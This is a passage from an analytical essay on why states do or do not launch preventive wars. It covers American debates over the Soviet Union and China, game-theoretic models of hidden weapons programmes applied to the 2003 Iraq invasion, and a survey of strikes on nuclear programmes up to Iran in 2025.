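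The private remarks are better evidence that Eisenhower considered attacking first, but they don't show that he favored it, since a president may ask an extreme question to make his advisers defend their policy. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and starving. His objection is close to Bismarck's, and it is also practical, because the winner would have had to govern the ruins or leave them.

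NSC 5440/1, a basic security policy paper of December 1954, settled the question of preventive war. It stated that the United States and its allies had to reject both preventive war and "acts intended to provoke war," so they could not bring one about by provocation either.

### China's bomb and the approach to Moscow

Ten years later the United States faced a smaller version of the same problem in China's nuclear program. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified records. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be one of the gravest problems in the world. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options ranging from sabotage and blockade to air strikes.

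Kennedy wanted Soviet help, or at least consent, because China and the Soviet Union were still formally allies despite their bitter quarrel. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a limited nuclear test ban, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested in either.

Robert Johnson, a policy planner at the State Department, argued that a Chinese bomb would change much less than people feared. China would have a few weapons and be exposed to overwhelming retaliation, so it would probably remain cautious. An attack might miss important sites, and China could rebuild the destroyed ones within a few years. Levy lists the same considerations for any limited strike: how the victim will respond, how much of its program the strike will destroy, and how long rebuilding will take.

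In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. They left open the option of striking the nuclear sites if war with China began for another reason, and they agreed to approach Moscow again. The Soviet ambassador replied that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted.

China tested its first bomb on October 16. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. They had therefore misjudged which plants mattered most, and the doubts about a strike were justified.

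Treistman (2017), in *The Preemptive Paradox*, argues that great powers rarely act against rising states because their current rivals worry them more. This argument fits 1964 well, when American leaders cared far more about the Soviet Union than about China. It doesn't fit Germany in 1936 or the Soviet Union in 1950, which were already the main rivals of the states that chose not to attack them.

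### Cost, doubt and conscience

A simple calculation shows how the practical reasons for restraint combine. Suppose a preventive war means a loss of 10, and a later war against a stronger enemy means a loss of 50. The preventive war removes the threat half the time and otherwise changes nothing.

| Chance of a later war if the state waits | Chance of a later war if the attack fails | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of attacking |
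|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 32.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 15 | 17.5 |
| 30% | 80% | 15 | 30 |

The first row describes people who thought a war with the Soviet Union was nearly inevitable, for whom attacking is less harmful than waiting. The second row describes people who thought war was merely possible and should have waited, even if their other estimates were the same. The third row adds Silverstone's concern that a failed attack makes the enemy want revenge, which makes attacking twice as harmful as waiting. Much of the American debate can therefore be read as a disagreement about how likely a later war was, and the advocates of attack turned out to be wrong about that.

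Moral objections are harder to assess because they nearly always appeared alongside practical ones. Truman had ordered the atomic bombing of two cities, so he presumably objected more to starting a war than to using the weapon. A good test would be a leader who was certain that an attack would succeed with little loss and still refused on principle, but none of these cases provides one. Eisenhower in 1954 probably comes closest, but he also expected a terrible aftermath.

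Other countries mattered in every case. Britain refused to join France in 1936, and the countries of Western Europe would have been the first victims of a Soviet response to an American attack in 1950. In 1963 the United States sought the consent of the Soviet Union, its main enemy, and failed to get it. Countries that are consulted can refuse, and they often have less to fear from the rising state than the country consulting them does.

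### Do democracies hold back?

Randall Schweller thought the form of government explained most of this restraint. He claimed in 1992 that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger, while declining authoritarian leaders preferred to fight. He expected a declining democracy to accommodate a democratic challenger but to respond to an authoritarian one with defensive alliances and more weapons.

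Elections are one mechanism that can discourage a declining democracy from attacking. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, said he could not have asked voters to support rearmament in 1935 without losing. If rearmament was that unpopular, it would have been much harder to win support for an attack on Germany. Levy adds that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war.

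Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, after the Czech arms sale, is the most direct counterexample to Schweller's claim. Critics writing later can also cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Israeli and American attacks on nuclear programs. Levy considers the claim too strong for this reason, though he finds it plausible that democracies are less likely than other states to fight preventive wars.

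Schweller's definitions exclude most of these examples. A war needs at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a single air raid doesn't count. The claim also covers only strong opponents, which excludes Iraq in 2003 because it was far weaker than the United States. Israel in 1956 is harder to exclude, since Egypt was a larger country with a growing army. One could argue that constant danger had made Israel an unusual democracy, and Schweller cites figures showing that defense took almost half of Israel's budget between 1966 and 1975. But a rule that exempts democracies in serious danger would explain little about how democracies act when they feel threatened.

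The narrower claim, about democracies and rivals of similar strength, may still be true, but there is little evidence for it. If democracies and authoritarian states both attacked in 30 percent of their serious declines, there would still be about a 17 percent chance that five democratic declines would all pass without an attack. With ten declines, the chance falls to about 3 percent, but ten clear cases are hard to find.

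Bismarck's refusals also show that restraint does not require a democracy, and democratic opinion can change. Silverstone, who has written a book on preventive war and American democracy, told the Carnegie Council that preventive war became politically acceptable in the United States only in the 1990s. The country was a democracy throughout, so something else must explain the change, and the obvious candidate is the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left it facing much weaker opponents.

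### Whether the conditions for attack existed

The theory of preventive war is consistent with these cases if one of its conditions was missing in each. The table lists the leaders' expectations, as far as they can be known from the records.

| Decision not to attack | Did leaders expect a lasting decline? | Did they expect an attack to remove the threat? | What they feared from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
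| Germany, 1875 and 1887 | Yes | Only for a time | A coalition of the other great powers |
| Britain, 1936 | No, they expected to recover by about 1940 | No | Fighting too early and leaving Europe unstable |
| France, 1936 | Yes | Not without Britain | Fighting Germany alone |
| United States, 1945 to 1950 | Yes | No | Soviet conquest of Western Europe |
| United States, 1953 to 1954 | Yes | Possibly | Ruin across Europe and the Soviet Union |
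| United States, 1963 to 1964 | Only a slight one | No, they expected a delay of a few years | War with China and diplomatic isolation |

In most of these cases, at least one condition for striking first was clearly not met. Britain did not expect to keep declining, and China's bomb threatened only a small loss. The United States in 1953 and 1954 is the hardest case for the theory, because its leaders expected a large and permanent loss and had the forces to strike first with great effect.

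This kind of explanation is a little too easy, however, because after any peaceful outcome a historian can find some cost or doubt that might have been decisive. Japan in 1941 had a much worse chance of winning than the United States did in 1954, but it attacked anyway. High costs and poor odds therefore don't guarantee restraint.

Japan and the United States differed most in what they expected from peace. Japan's leaders thought waiting meant running out of fuel and giving up their empire. Eisenhower could expect the United States to remain rich, well armed and allied with Western Europe even after the Soviets had built their bombs. A large Soviet arsenal would make a future war disastrous for both sides, which would also make it harder for Moscow to extract concessions by threatening one. The United States was losing its safety from attack but would keep most of what it already had. Comparing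 only the size of each country's decline in military power would miss this difference.

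## Iraq in 2003 and the problem of hidden weapons programmes

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argued in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, not from economic growth. Most models of decline treat these shifts as something that simply happens, ignoring the difference between economic growth, which can occur without any plan for war, and a deliberate decision to build a nuclear weapon. If so, the rising party chooses whether to arm, and the other side can influence that choice by threatening to attack.

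The two political scientists, both then at Yale University, applied their model to the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In their account, the United States attacked to stop a nuclear weapons programme that turned out not to exist.

### The decision to arm

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. A is the party that fears decline and B is the one that could arm. As in the earlier two-round model, they divide a prize worth 1 in each round, and the winner of a first-round war takes the prize in both. The game goes in this order:

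1. B decides whether to arm, which costs it 0.1. The weapon won't be ready until the second round.
2. A looks for evidence. If B is arming, A finds out half the time. If B is not arming, A finds nothing.
3. A either attacks or offers B a share of the first prize, which B can accept or fight over.
4. In the second round, both sides can see whether B has the weapon, and A makes another offer.

A is certain to beat an unarmed B, but if B had the weapon, A's chance of winning would fall to 0.3. War reduces A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.2. An unarmed B has to accept getting nothing, because it would lose a war. An armed B could expect 0.5 from fighting (its 0.7 chance of winning minus the 0.2 lost to war), so A would have to give it 0.5 of the second prize.

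| | A attacks in the first round | A does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| B does not arm | A gets 1.9, B gets −0.2 | A gets 2, B gets 0 |
| B arms | A gets 1.9, B gets −0.3 | A gets 1.5, B gets 0.4 |

If A could always see what B was doing, there would be peace. If B armed, A would attack, since it would get 1.9 from attacking and 1.5 from not attacking. B would therefore get −0.3 from arming and 0 from not arming, so it would not arm, and A would have no reason to attack. Debs and Monteiro find that this holds however large the potential shift is, since a larger shift only makes the threat of attack more believable.

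There is also no war if the weapon barely lowers A's chance of winning. Attacking is worthwhile for A only if the drop is greater than the total cost of war, which is 0.3 here. If the weapon cut A's chance only to 0.75, A would lose 0.05 by tolerating it and 0.1 by attacking, so A would tolerate it. B would then arm only if the weapon was worth its price.

The danger comes from a large shift in power that B can hide. If A attacked only when it had evidence, B would gain by arming, because A would fail to detect it half the time. But if B always armed, A would always attack, and B would do better not to arm. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behavior, B arms a third of the time, and when A finds no evidence of arming, it still attacks a third of the time.

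Over 18 such encounters, B would arm in six on average. A would discover three of these programs and attack. It would also attack one of the three it missed, and the other two would produce a weapon. In the remaining 12 encounters B would not arm, but A would attack in four of them anyway. Half of A's eight attacks would therefore hit a party that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken" rather than accidental, since A attacks on purpose and is wrong only about whether B is arming.

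This uncertainty hurts B even when it is innocent. B gets about −0.07 on average, compared with 0 if A could see everything, and A gets 1.9 instead of 2. Both would benefit from effective inspections, even imperfect ones. In this example, about a 57 percent chance of detecting a program is enough to make arming not worthwhile for B.

### Why effective attacks tend to hit the wrong target

One of the model's stranger results is that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to target a state that is not arming. The table shows how the outcome changes with A's cost of attacking and its chance of detecting a program.

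| Chance of detecting arming | A's cost of attacking | How often B arms | How often A attacks | Share of attacks on an unarmed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 18% | 39% | 69% |
| 60% or more | 0.10 | Never | Never | No attacks |

When A has less to lose from attacking, it is willing to act on weaker suspicion. B knows this and arms less often. The attacks that still happen are therefore more likely to be mistakes.

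An ineffective attack has the opposite result. If an attack destroyed B's program only half the time, B would arm even if it knew that A would attack, because it would still have a good chance of getting the weapon. A would attack every time, and it would never be wrong in believing that B was arming.

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, also say that war becomes more likely as its costs fall relative to the shift in power it would prevent. In the example, lower costs create the danger because A never attacks if doing so costs more than 0.5. But once attacking is worthwhile, a further fall in A's costs slightly reduces the number of attacks because it deters arming more often.

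Uncertainty doesn't always make war more likely, either. *Peaceful Uncertainty* examines states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present strength, and finds that models without this uncertainty predict too many wars. The two results are compatible because the uncertainty is of different kinds. Doubt about how fast a rival's economy will grow can make its rise look less threatening, and the rival can't exploit that doubt by secretly deciding to grow, whereas doubt about a weapons program gives it a reason to start one.

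### What Washington feared from Iraq

In 2003 the United States was far stronger than Iraq, and in Levy's view a state with such a large lead has little reason for preventive war. But an Iraqi nuclear weapon could have quickly taken away one important American advantage. Debs and Monteiro argue that it would have protected Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator, from any outside attempt to remove him.

The American lead also made an attack look easy and low-risk. The United States had defeated Iraq easily in 1991, and with the Soviet Union gone it could attack without risking war against another great power. Debs and Monteiro say that the expected cost of invading was orders of magnitude smaller than the cost of deterring a nuclear-armed Saddam.

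In this account, the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 explain the timing of the war. They shook the US government's confidence that its intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time, and raised the fear that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. Vice President Dick Cheney is associated with a "one percent doctrine", under which the United States should treat unlikely but catastrophic threats as if they were certain.

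In the model, A should attack if the probability that B is arming, multiplied by A's loss from letting it arm, is greater than A's loss from attacking. The doctrine of acting on a 1 percent suspicion therefore makes sense only if the loss from letting B arm is at least 100 times the loss from attacking. If the loss from attacking turns out to be ten times what A expected, the minimum probability rises from 1 percent to 10 percent.

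North Korea had a more advanced nuclear program than Iraq, but the United States did not invade it. Debs and Monteiro point out that North Korea could have done terrible damage to American allies with conventional weapons, so a war there would have been much more destructive. They add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less than an Iraqi one, because the United States already had few military options against North Korea. The first reason is more convincing, because a North Korean bomb could still threaten new targets and encourage other countries to build their own.

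### What inspectors could show

Iraq let United Nations inspectors back in in autumn 2002, after nearly four years. *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (Butt, 2019) reports that they made more than 700 visits to over 500 suspected sites between November and March. They found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The CIA director gave them the locations of about three dozen suspected sites, and they found nothing there either.

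A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden weapons programme but can't reduce it to zero. Suppose American officials initially saw a 50 percent chance that Iraq had one, and that a round of inspections would find an existing programme 80 percent of the time. After one round that finds nothing, the probability falls to about 17 percent. After a second, independent round, it falls to about 4 percent. That would reassure most people, but it is still too high for someone prepared to act on a 1 percent chance.

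Saddam's government obstructed weapons inspectors through much of the 1990s. PBS (2004) reported that it also avoided keeping written records. This helped it hide weapons while it had them, but later made it hard to prove they were gone.

Saddam Hussein had reasons to be vague about his weapons. The American team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that he wanted Iran, Israel and opponents at home to remain unsure what he had. He may also have feared that inspectors would expose his personal security arrangements. That fear was reasonable, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that they had collected intelligence through earlier inspections.

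Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes another obstacle. Iraq wanted the United Nations to lift its economic sanctions, but continued denial kept them in place and each new admission made it less likely that they would end. A country that has lied before can therefore look guilty both when it conceals things and when it confesses. Iraq's leaders struggled over how much to reveal and had trouble getting subordinates to carry out their decisions.

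In 2003 the United States attacked a state that was not arming. After the invasion, about 1,200 inspectors spent 15 months looking for hidden weapons. They concluded that Saddam had destroyed his last ones more than a decade earlier, Salon (2004) reported. According to RFE/RL, Charles Duelfer, who led the final part of the search, testified that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and that there was "no evidence" Iraq had restarted it.

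Duelfer's team also concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild his weapons one day. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) states that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild them. If so, even perfect proof that Iraq was unarmed in 2003 would not have removed the commitment problem, because he couldn't credibly promise not to rearm later. But the evidence of his intentions is thin. It consists mainly of his cryptic remarks and his aides' interpretations of them, and the team found no concrete plans.

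### Misperception or a reasonable gamble

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, agrees that Iraq could not make a believable promise to stay unarmed. But he doubts that two rational governments would have gone to war. He thinks both deceived themselves. American leaders were convinced that Saddam was uniquely evil, while Saddam misjudged American resolve and sent confusing signals because he was addressing several audiences at once. Lake concludes that researchers need a theory of war that allows for such errors.

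Lake also objected that nearly everyone in Washington was sure Iraq was developing banned weapons, so there was little real uncertainty. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not certain Iraq was arming but could not rule it out, and could not be confident of catching a future program in time. They accept that both sides made mistakes, but argue that these were not necessary for the war and so did not cause it.

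This reply only partly succeeds. The model takes the expected cost of war as given, and American leaders badly underestimated it. Lake points out that bargaining theory ignores the cost of governing a country after defeating it, a cost that proved enormous in Iraq. If a realistic estimate would have made the invasion look unwise, the underestimate was a necessary cause of the war.

Debs and Monteiro also concede that the Bush administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof that Iraq was disarmed. Their theory can explain why a government with that standard would attack Iraq rather than North Korea, but not why it set the standard so high. They stress that explaining the war does not justify it, and that the conditions that made the war attractive also made it more likely to be a mistake.

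Spaniel raised a different objection, arguing that inspections are useful even when they miss things, because they stop a state from building a weapon in the cheapest places. When a program is more expensive, it is easier to persuade the state to give it up in exchange for concessions.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that A cannot detect arming. B expects to gain 0.5 from the weapon at a cost of 0.1, so A would have to offer at least 0.4 to make arming pointless. That would leave A with 1.6, less than the 1.9 it gets by attacking. But if inspections raised the cost of arming to 0.45, an offer of 0.05 would be enough and A would keep 1.95. This assumes that B trusts A to pay, which is more plausible in a long relationship, where B could start arming if the payments stopped.

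Spaniel thinks Iraq had reached this point shortly before the war. Saddam had little reason to cooperate fully while the United States responded to his violations with occasional air strikes. Once 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait, he could see the threat was serious. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, later described Iraqi officials as almost frantic to provide material and find people for him to interview. The Bush administration could have negotiated then, but it invaded the following month.

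Debs and Monteiro answered that Blix wrote this with hindsight and that his reports to the UN had remained ambiguous until the war began. They also argued that fear of a future program might have been enough to cause war even if Washington had known that Iraq had none in March 2003. This position is consistent, but it makes transparency a much harder condition to meet, because Iraq would have had to convince the United States both that it had no program that spring and that inspectors could keep watching for years.

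### Whether weapons were the reason

All of this assumes that the United States invaded because it feared Iraqi weapons, which Butt doubts. He objects that Debs and Monteiro support their claim with four quotations, taken from a memoir and from public statements officials made while the administration was trying to win support for the war. These statements show that weapons were central to the public case for war, but not that they were the motive.

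The administration's attitude to the inspections is stronger evidence for his view. A government that feared hidden weapons should have wanted to learn more and become less eager for war as the searches found nothing. Instead, the United States gave the inspectors little help and rejected several Iraqi offers made through intermediaries, including one to let American troops or FBI agents search the country. In July 2002, the head of British intelligence told Prime Minister Tony Blair that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy."

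The United States also had time to wait. Butt cites a secret assessment from February 2002 that Iraq would need at least five years to build a nuclear device, even if it escaped sanctions, and two more to build a warhead. In the model, A has to decide before the weapon is ready, but nothing forced the United States to decide in March 2003. A defender of the invasion could reply that Saddam was cooperating only because of the troops on his border, who couldn't stay there indefinitely. That might justify a deadline, but probably not one so early.

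Butt himself explains the invasion as a "performative war." He argues that the September 11 attacks had damaged the United States' reputation as a power nobody dared to challenge, and that defeating Afghanistan was not enough to restore it. Iraq was a weak and widely disliked opponent whose defeat would frighten others. On the day of the attacks, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly said the country needed to bomb something else to show that it was "big and strong."

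If Butt is right, the United States was still trying to prevent decline, but it was a decline in reputation that Iraq had not caused. On his account, no amount of Iraqi openness would have prevented the war, since only a military victory could protect that reputation. Butt acknowledges that nobody can yet rule out a sincere fear of Iraqi weapons as a motive. His interviews with former officials are useful but anonymous, and some interviewees had worked on the inspections that the invasion cut short.

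In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), the historian Joseph Stieb sorts the wider debate into two camps. One camp thinks the main motive was security after September 11, while the other thinks it was American dominance, with some also citing a wish to spread democracy. Many in the second camp see a central role for neoconservatives, a loose movement that favored using American power to promote democracy. Skeptics reply that neither Bush nor his most senior advisers were neoconservatives.

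The camp that sees security as the motive has trouble explaining why the United States chose Iraq over countries with more advanced weapons programs or closer ties to terrorists. The dominance camp cannot easily explain why the invasion did not come earlier, for example after the inspectors left in 1998, the same year Congress made removing Saddam official policy.

The date of Bush's decision matters most for the model, because Iraqi openness could have prevented the war only if he had not yet decided. According to Stieb, the historian Melvyn Leffler thinks that Bush remained undecided until January 2003 and meant the inspections as a real test. Michael Mazarr thinks that by the end of 2001 the administration had committed itself to overthrowing Saddam. Stieb agrees with Mazarr, partly because the administration set a standard for the inspections that Iraq was almost bound to fail.

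New documents have not settled this. Blair wrote to Bush in October 2001 that he had no doubt they needed to "deal with Saddam" and that they could devise a strategy for doing so later. Leffler reads the letter as a loose timetable for pressing Iraq to disarm, while Butt reads it as an agreement to remove Saddam. A record of what Bush planned to do if the inspectors declared Iraq free of banned weapons would be much better evidence.

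## Attacks on nuclear programmes, from the Second World War to Iran in 2026

Acquiring a first nuclear weapon is probably the clearest example of a large gain in power that other states can foresee. Fewer than thirty states have had a program to build one. Researchers' list of these programs is the closest thing to a full record of foreseeable power shifts, because it includes the ones that nobody tried to stop by force.

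The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began studying the historical record after Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. In their 2010 paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, they used data from 1941 to 2000 to examine when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries that did not yet have the bomb.

### How often states attack nuclear programs

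Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* gives a longer survey that includes later cases. The table is based mainly on that survey and adds Iran's recent wars.

| Program | Attacks during a war already under way | Attacks outside a war | Attacks considered but not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway, 1942–44 | – | – |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; United States, 1991 | Israel, 1981 | – |
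| Iran | Iraq, from 1984 | Israel and the United States, 2025 and 2026 | – |
| Syria | – | Israel, 2007 | – |
| China | – | – | United States, early 1960s |
| Israel | – | – | Egypt, 1967 |
| South Africa | – | – | Soviet Union, 1970s |
| Pakistan | – | – | India, 1982 to 1987 |
| India | – | – | Pakistan, 1984 |
| North Korea | – | – | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 |

Most attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Of the sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only Israel's two raids, on Iraq and Syria, as peacetime strikes. They must be treating the American missile strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993, and the American and British bombing of 1998, as part of a continuing war with Iraq.

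A wartime attack is weak evidence that decline leads to war, since the attacker is already at war. In 1977 Israel proposed to Iran that they jointly strike Iraq's nuclear facilities, but Iran wasn't interested. Days after Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Iranian jets bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor on their way home from another raid.

To estimate a base rate, we also need to count the programmes that nobody attacked. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) gives long histories of sixteen states that worked toward a bomb at some point and shorter accounts of twelve more, including Algeria, Australia and Switzerland, for a total of 28. Wartime Germany is not on the list.

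Other states attacked three of the 28 (Iraq, Syria and Iran) outside a war already under way, or 11 percent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 percent. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 doesn't change the figure, because Iraq already counts as attacked. If we include attacks that a state seriously considered, the total rises to nine of the 28, or 32 percent.

Neither figure is quite the rate at which a threatened party strikes, because many of these programs, probably including Switzerland's, threatened nobody who could have attacked them. Among the nine programs that alarmed another state enough for it to consider an attack, the rate is three in nine, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent. The three-in-nine estimate is probably also too high, because it leaves out states that felt threatened but never got as far as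 a plan.

The rate also depends on the date of the count. Iran's covert nuclear work became public in 2002, and for more than twenty years afterward it would have counted as a program that Israel and the United States had chosen not to bomb. At the start of 2025 the rate was two in 28, or 7 percent.

Bombing is only one way to attack a nuclear program. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programs. Some of these cases date from the race to seize German scientists during the Second World War, so not all of them were peacetime attacks. The table leaves out these methods, which a government can use to slow a rival down with fewer resources than an air raid requires.

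### What predicts an attack

In Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical analysis, a history of violent conflict between two states makes an attack on a nuclear programme much more likely. They argue that a state fears a rival's bomb more if the two have fought before, because the rival might use it to settle the old dispute. Israel, for example, did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants. Relations were poor, but the two countries had never fought a major war against each other.

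Fox and colleagues (2020) later reran the analysis on the original data and got the same result, according to *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications. The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of about 1. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8.

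States are also more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian country's programme than a democracy's. Fuhrmann thinks this is because outsiders expect dictators to be less predictable and less bound by international norms. The finding may partly reflect alliances, since Britain, France and Australia were all allies of the United States, the country most able to attack them. Israel and India, which were democracies with less protection, both appear in the table.

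More surprisingly, in an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found no support for the idea that likely retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accepted serious consequences if they thought a particular rival's bomb would be dangerous enough.

Individual decisions suggest that the expected consequences of an attack do affect whether leaders order one. India's leaders held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because they expected the world to condemn them, and Washington thought the military consequences of strikes on China and North Korea would be too severe. The data include so few attacks that an analysis could easily miss a real effect. But leaders may cite these consequences to justify decisions they made for other reasons.

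A country's history of war and form of government change slowly, so they can't easily explain why one leader plans an attack and the next drops the idea. Whitlark (2021), in *All Options on the Table*, argues that the beliefs of individual leaders matter most. According to Georgia Tech, where she teaches, she began by asking why states attacked some targets and not others. Israel had bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007 but had not attacked Iran, and the United States had used force against Iraq but not against neighbours that seemed in a similar position.

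Whitlark (2022) uses evidence from before leaders took office to work out what they believed about nuclear weapons, so that she isn't inferring their beliefs from the decisions she wants to explain. One example is John F. Kennedy, whose student thesis, published as *Why England Slept*, argued for preparing early against foreign dangers. She concludes from this and other material that Kennedy doubted the United States could deter a nuclear-armed China and was likely to consider force, which he did as president.

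The method is sensible, but beliefs may better predict who will consider an attack than who will carry one out. George W. Bush invaded Iraq in 2003, at least officially over weapons that did not exist, yet four years later he refused to bomb a real reactor in Syria. His beliefs could have changed after Iraq, but evidence from before he took office wouldn't show that.

### Which states get the bomb

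Attacks may be rare because the threat of one often deters a state from seeking a bomb. This happens in Debs and Monteiro's formal model of hidden arming, and their *Nuclear Politics* applies the idea to the historical record. They argue that a state builds a bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the extra security outweighs the burden of the programme. It has the opportunity if its enemies would lose more by attacking it than by living with its bomb.

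A state with a strong army is less willing to build a bomb because it can already defend itself, but it has more opportunity to build one because an attacker would suffer heavier losses. A weak state needs a bomb most but is least likely to finish one. A powerful ally can make up for this weakness by making an attack more dangerous for the attacker, but a state whose ally reliably protects all its interests no longer needs the bomb.

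Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and Debs and Monteiro report that none was a weak state without a nuclear-armed ally ready to retaliate on its behalf. They also report that no state facing a credible threat of attack has built a bomb in secret and presented it as an accomplished fact. If they are right, some of the programs that ended peacefully did so because their governments feared an attack. The 11 percent rate would then understate how often threatened parties were prepared to strike.

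Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, explains the failures differently, blaming bad management and weak institutions for the slow progress of many programs since 1970. Debs and Monteiro answer that this can explain why a program is slow, but not why a government gives it up. A long delay also gives enemies more time to attack. The pattern Debs and Monteiro find depends on which states are judged "weak", and with only ten successes, one or two different judgments would break the pattern.

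### Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and North Korea in 1994

Israel carried out its two raids in nearly ideal conditions. Iraq and Syria each relied on one main facility, and neither was close to having a bomb. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister in 1981, expected an enormous loss from waiting. He said that Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and warned of another Holocaust. The raid on Osiraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian but did Israel little harm. Israel already had nuclear weapons, so it was protecting a regional monopoly.

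France had supplied Osiraq for peaceful purposes, under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards meant to detect any military use, but this did not reassure Israel. A reactor that produces electricity or medical isotopes can also produce plutonium, so inspectors can report how a government is using it but can't guarantee how it will be used later.

Syria was building its reactor with North Korean help and had not yet switched it on when Israel found it. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the mission would have been easy, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel then destroyed the reactor itself, and few governments complained. Unlike the United States, Israel bordered Syria and had fought it several times.

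North Korea was a much more dangerous opponent for the United States. In the early 1990s the IAEA found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants and asked for special inspections, and the country announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the American defense secretary, later wrote that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it." They settled instead for the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea would stay in the treaty and receive reactors to generate electricity.

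The agreement did not last, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, twelve years after the crisis. Critics can reasonably call this a failure, but there had been no second Korean war, and an attack that delayed the programme by twelve years would probably count as a success.

### Whether the 1981 raid slowed Iraq down

Supporters of preventive strikes often cite the raid on Osiraq. It destroyed what many saw as the center of Iraq's nuclear program, and France, the program's main supplier, refused to help afterward. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that some past attacks made it harder for the target to build a bomb, though the delay from the peacetime raids was probably modest.

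A summary published by the Belfer Center judges the raid on Osiraq much less favorably. It reports recent evidence that Iraq intended to use the reactor to learn skills it could apply if it later acquired a better one outside international inspection, not to make plutonium for weapons there. In this account, the raid set off a far more focused and determined effort to build a bomb, and Iraq was about to succeed when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it.

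Both sides could be right, because a raid can delay a bomb and also make it more likely. Suppose that without the raid, Iraq had a 30 percent chance of committing to a weapon and would have needed ten years to build it. After the raid, the chance rises to 80 percent, but the work takes thirteen years. The raid then delays the bomb by three years if Iraq would have tried anyway, but it more than doubles the chance that Iraq eventually builds one.

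These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on what Saddam would have done if Israel had not attacked. He might have started a serious weapons program in the 1980s anyway, since he was fighting a long war with Iran. There is good evidence that the raid made him more determined to build a bomb, but nobody can say how much it raised the probability that he would get one.

### Iran before June 2025

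Iran learned from Iraq and Syria to spread out its facilities. It enriched uranium at Natanz and in a plant near Qom that it revealed only in 2009, and had other important sites at Arak, Isfahan and Bushehr. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack was less likely than the news suggested, partly because it probably wouldn't work. Iran might have secret sites that an attacker would miss, and it had enough trained people to rebuild quickly.

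Their other reason was that neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. This was no longer true of Israel by 2025, because Israel and Iran had bombed each other in April and October 2024. Their prediction therefore looks better than it did at first, since the condition they thought was missing arose before Israel attacked. But the conflict was already escalating by then, which makes it harder to isolate the nuclear programme as the cause of the attack.

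Israel had meanwhile relied on covert attacks. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes sabotage, killings of scientists and cyberattacks attributed to Israel since 2007, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Horschig treats such operations as a third option for states that think diplomacy has failed and war is unwise.

Diplomacy had worked for a while after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying, and reimposed the sanctions. Iran then enriched uranium beyond the agreed limits. Commitment problems usually concern whether the rising party will keep its promises, but here the stronger party left the deal first.

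### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations for the first time in twenty years. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day, and American aircraft later struck nuclear facilities in Iran. A ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days.

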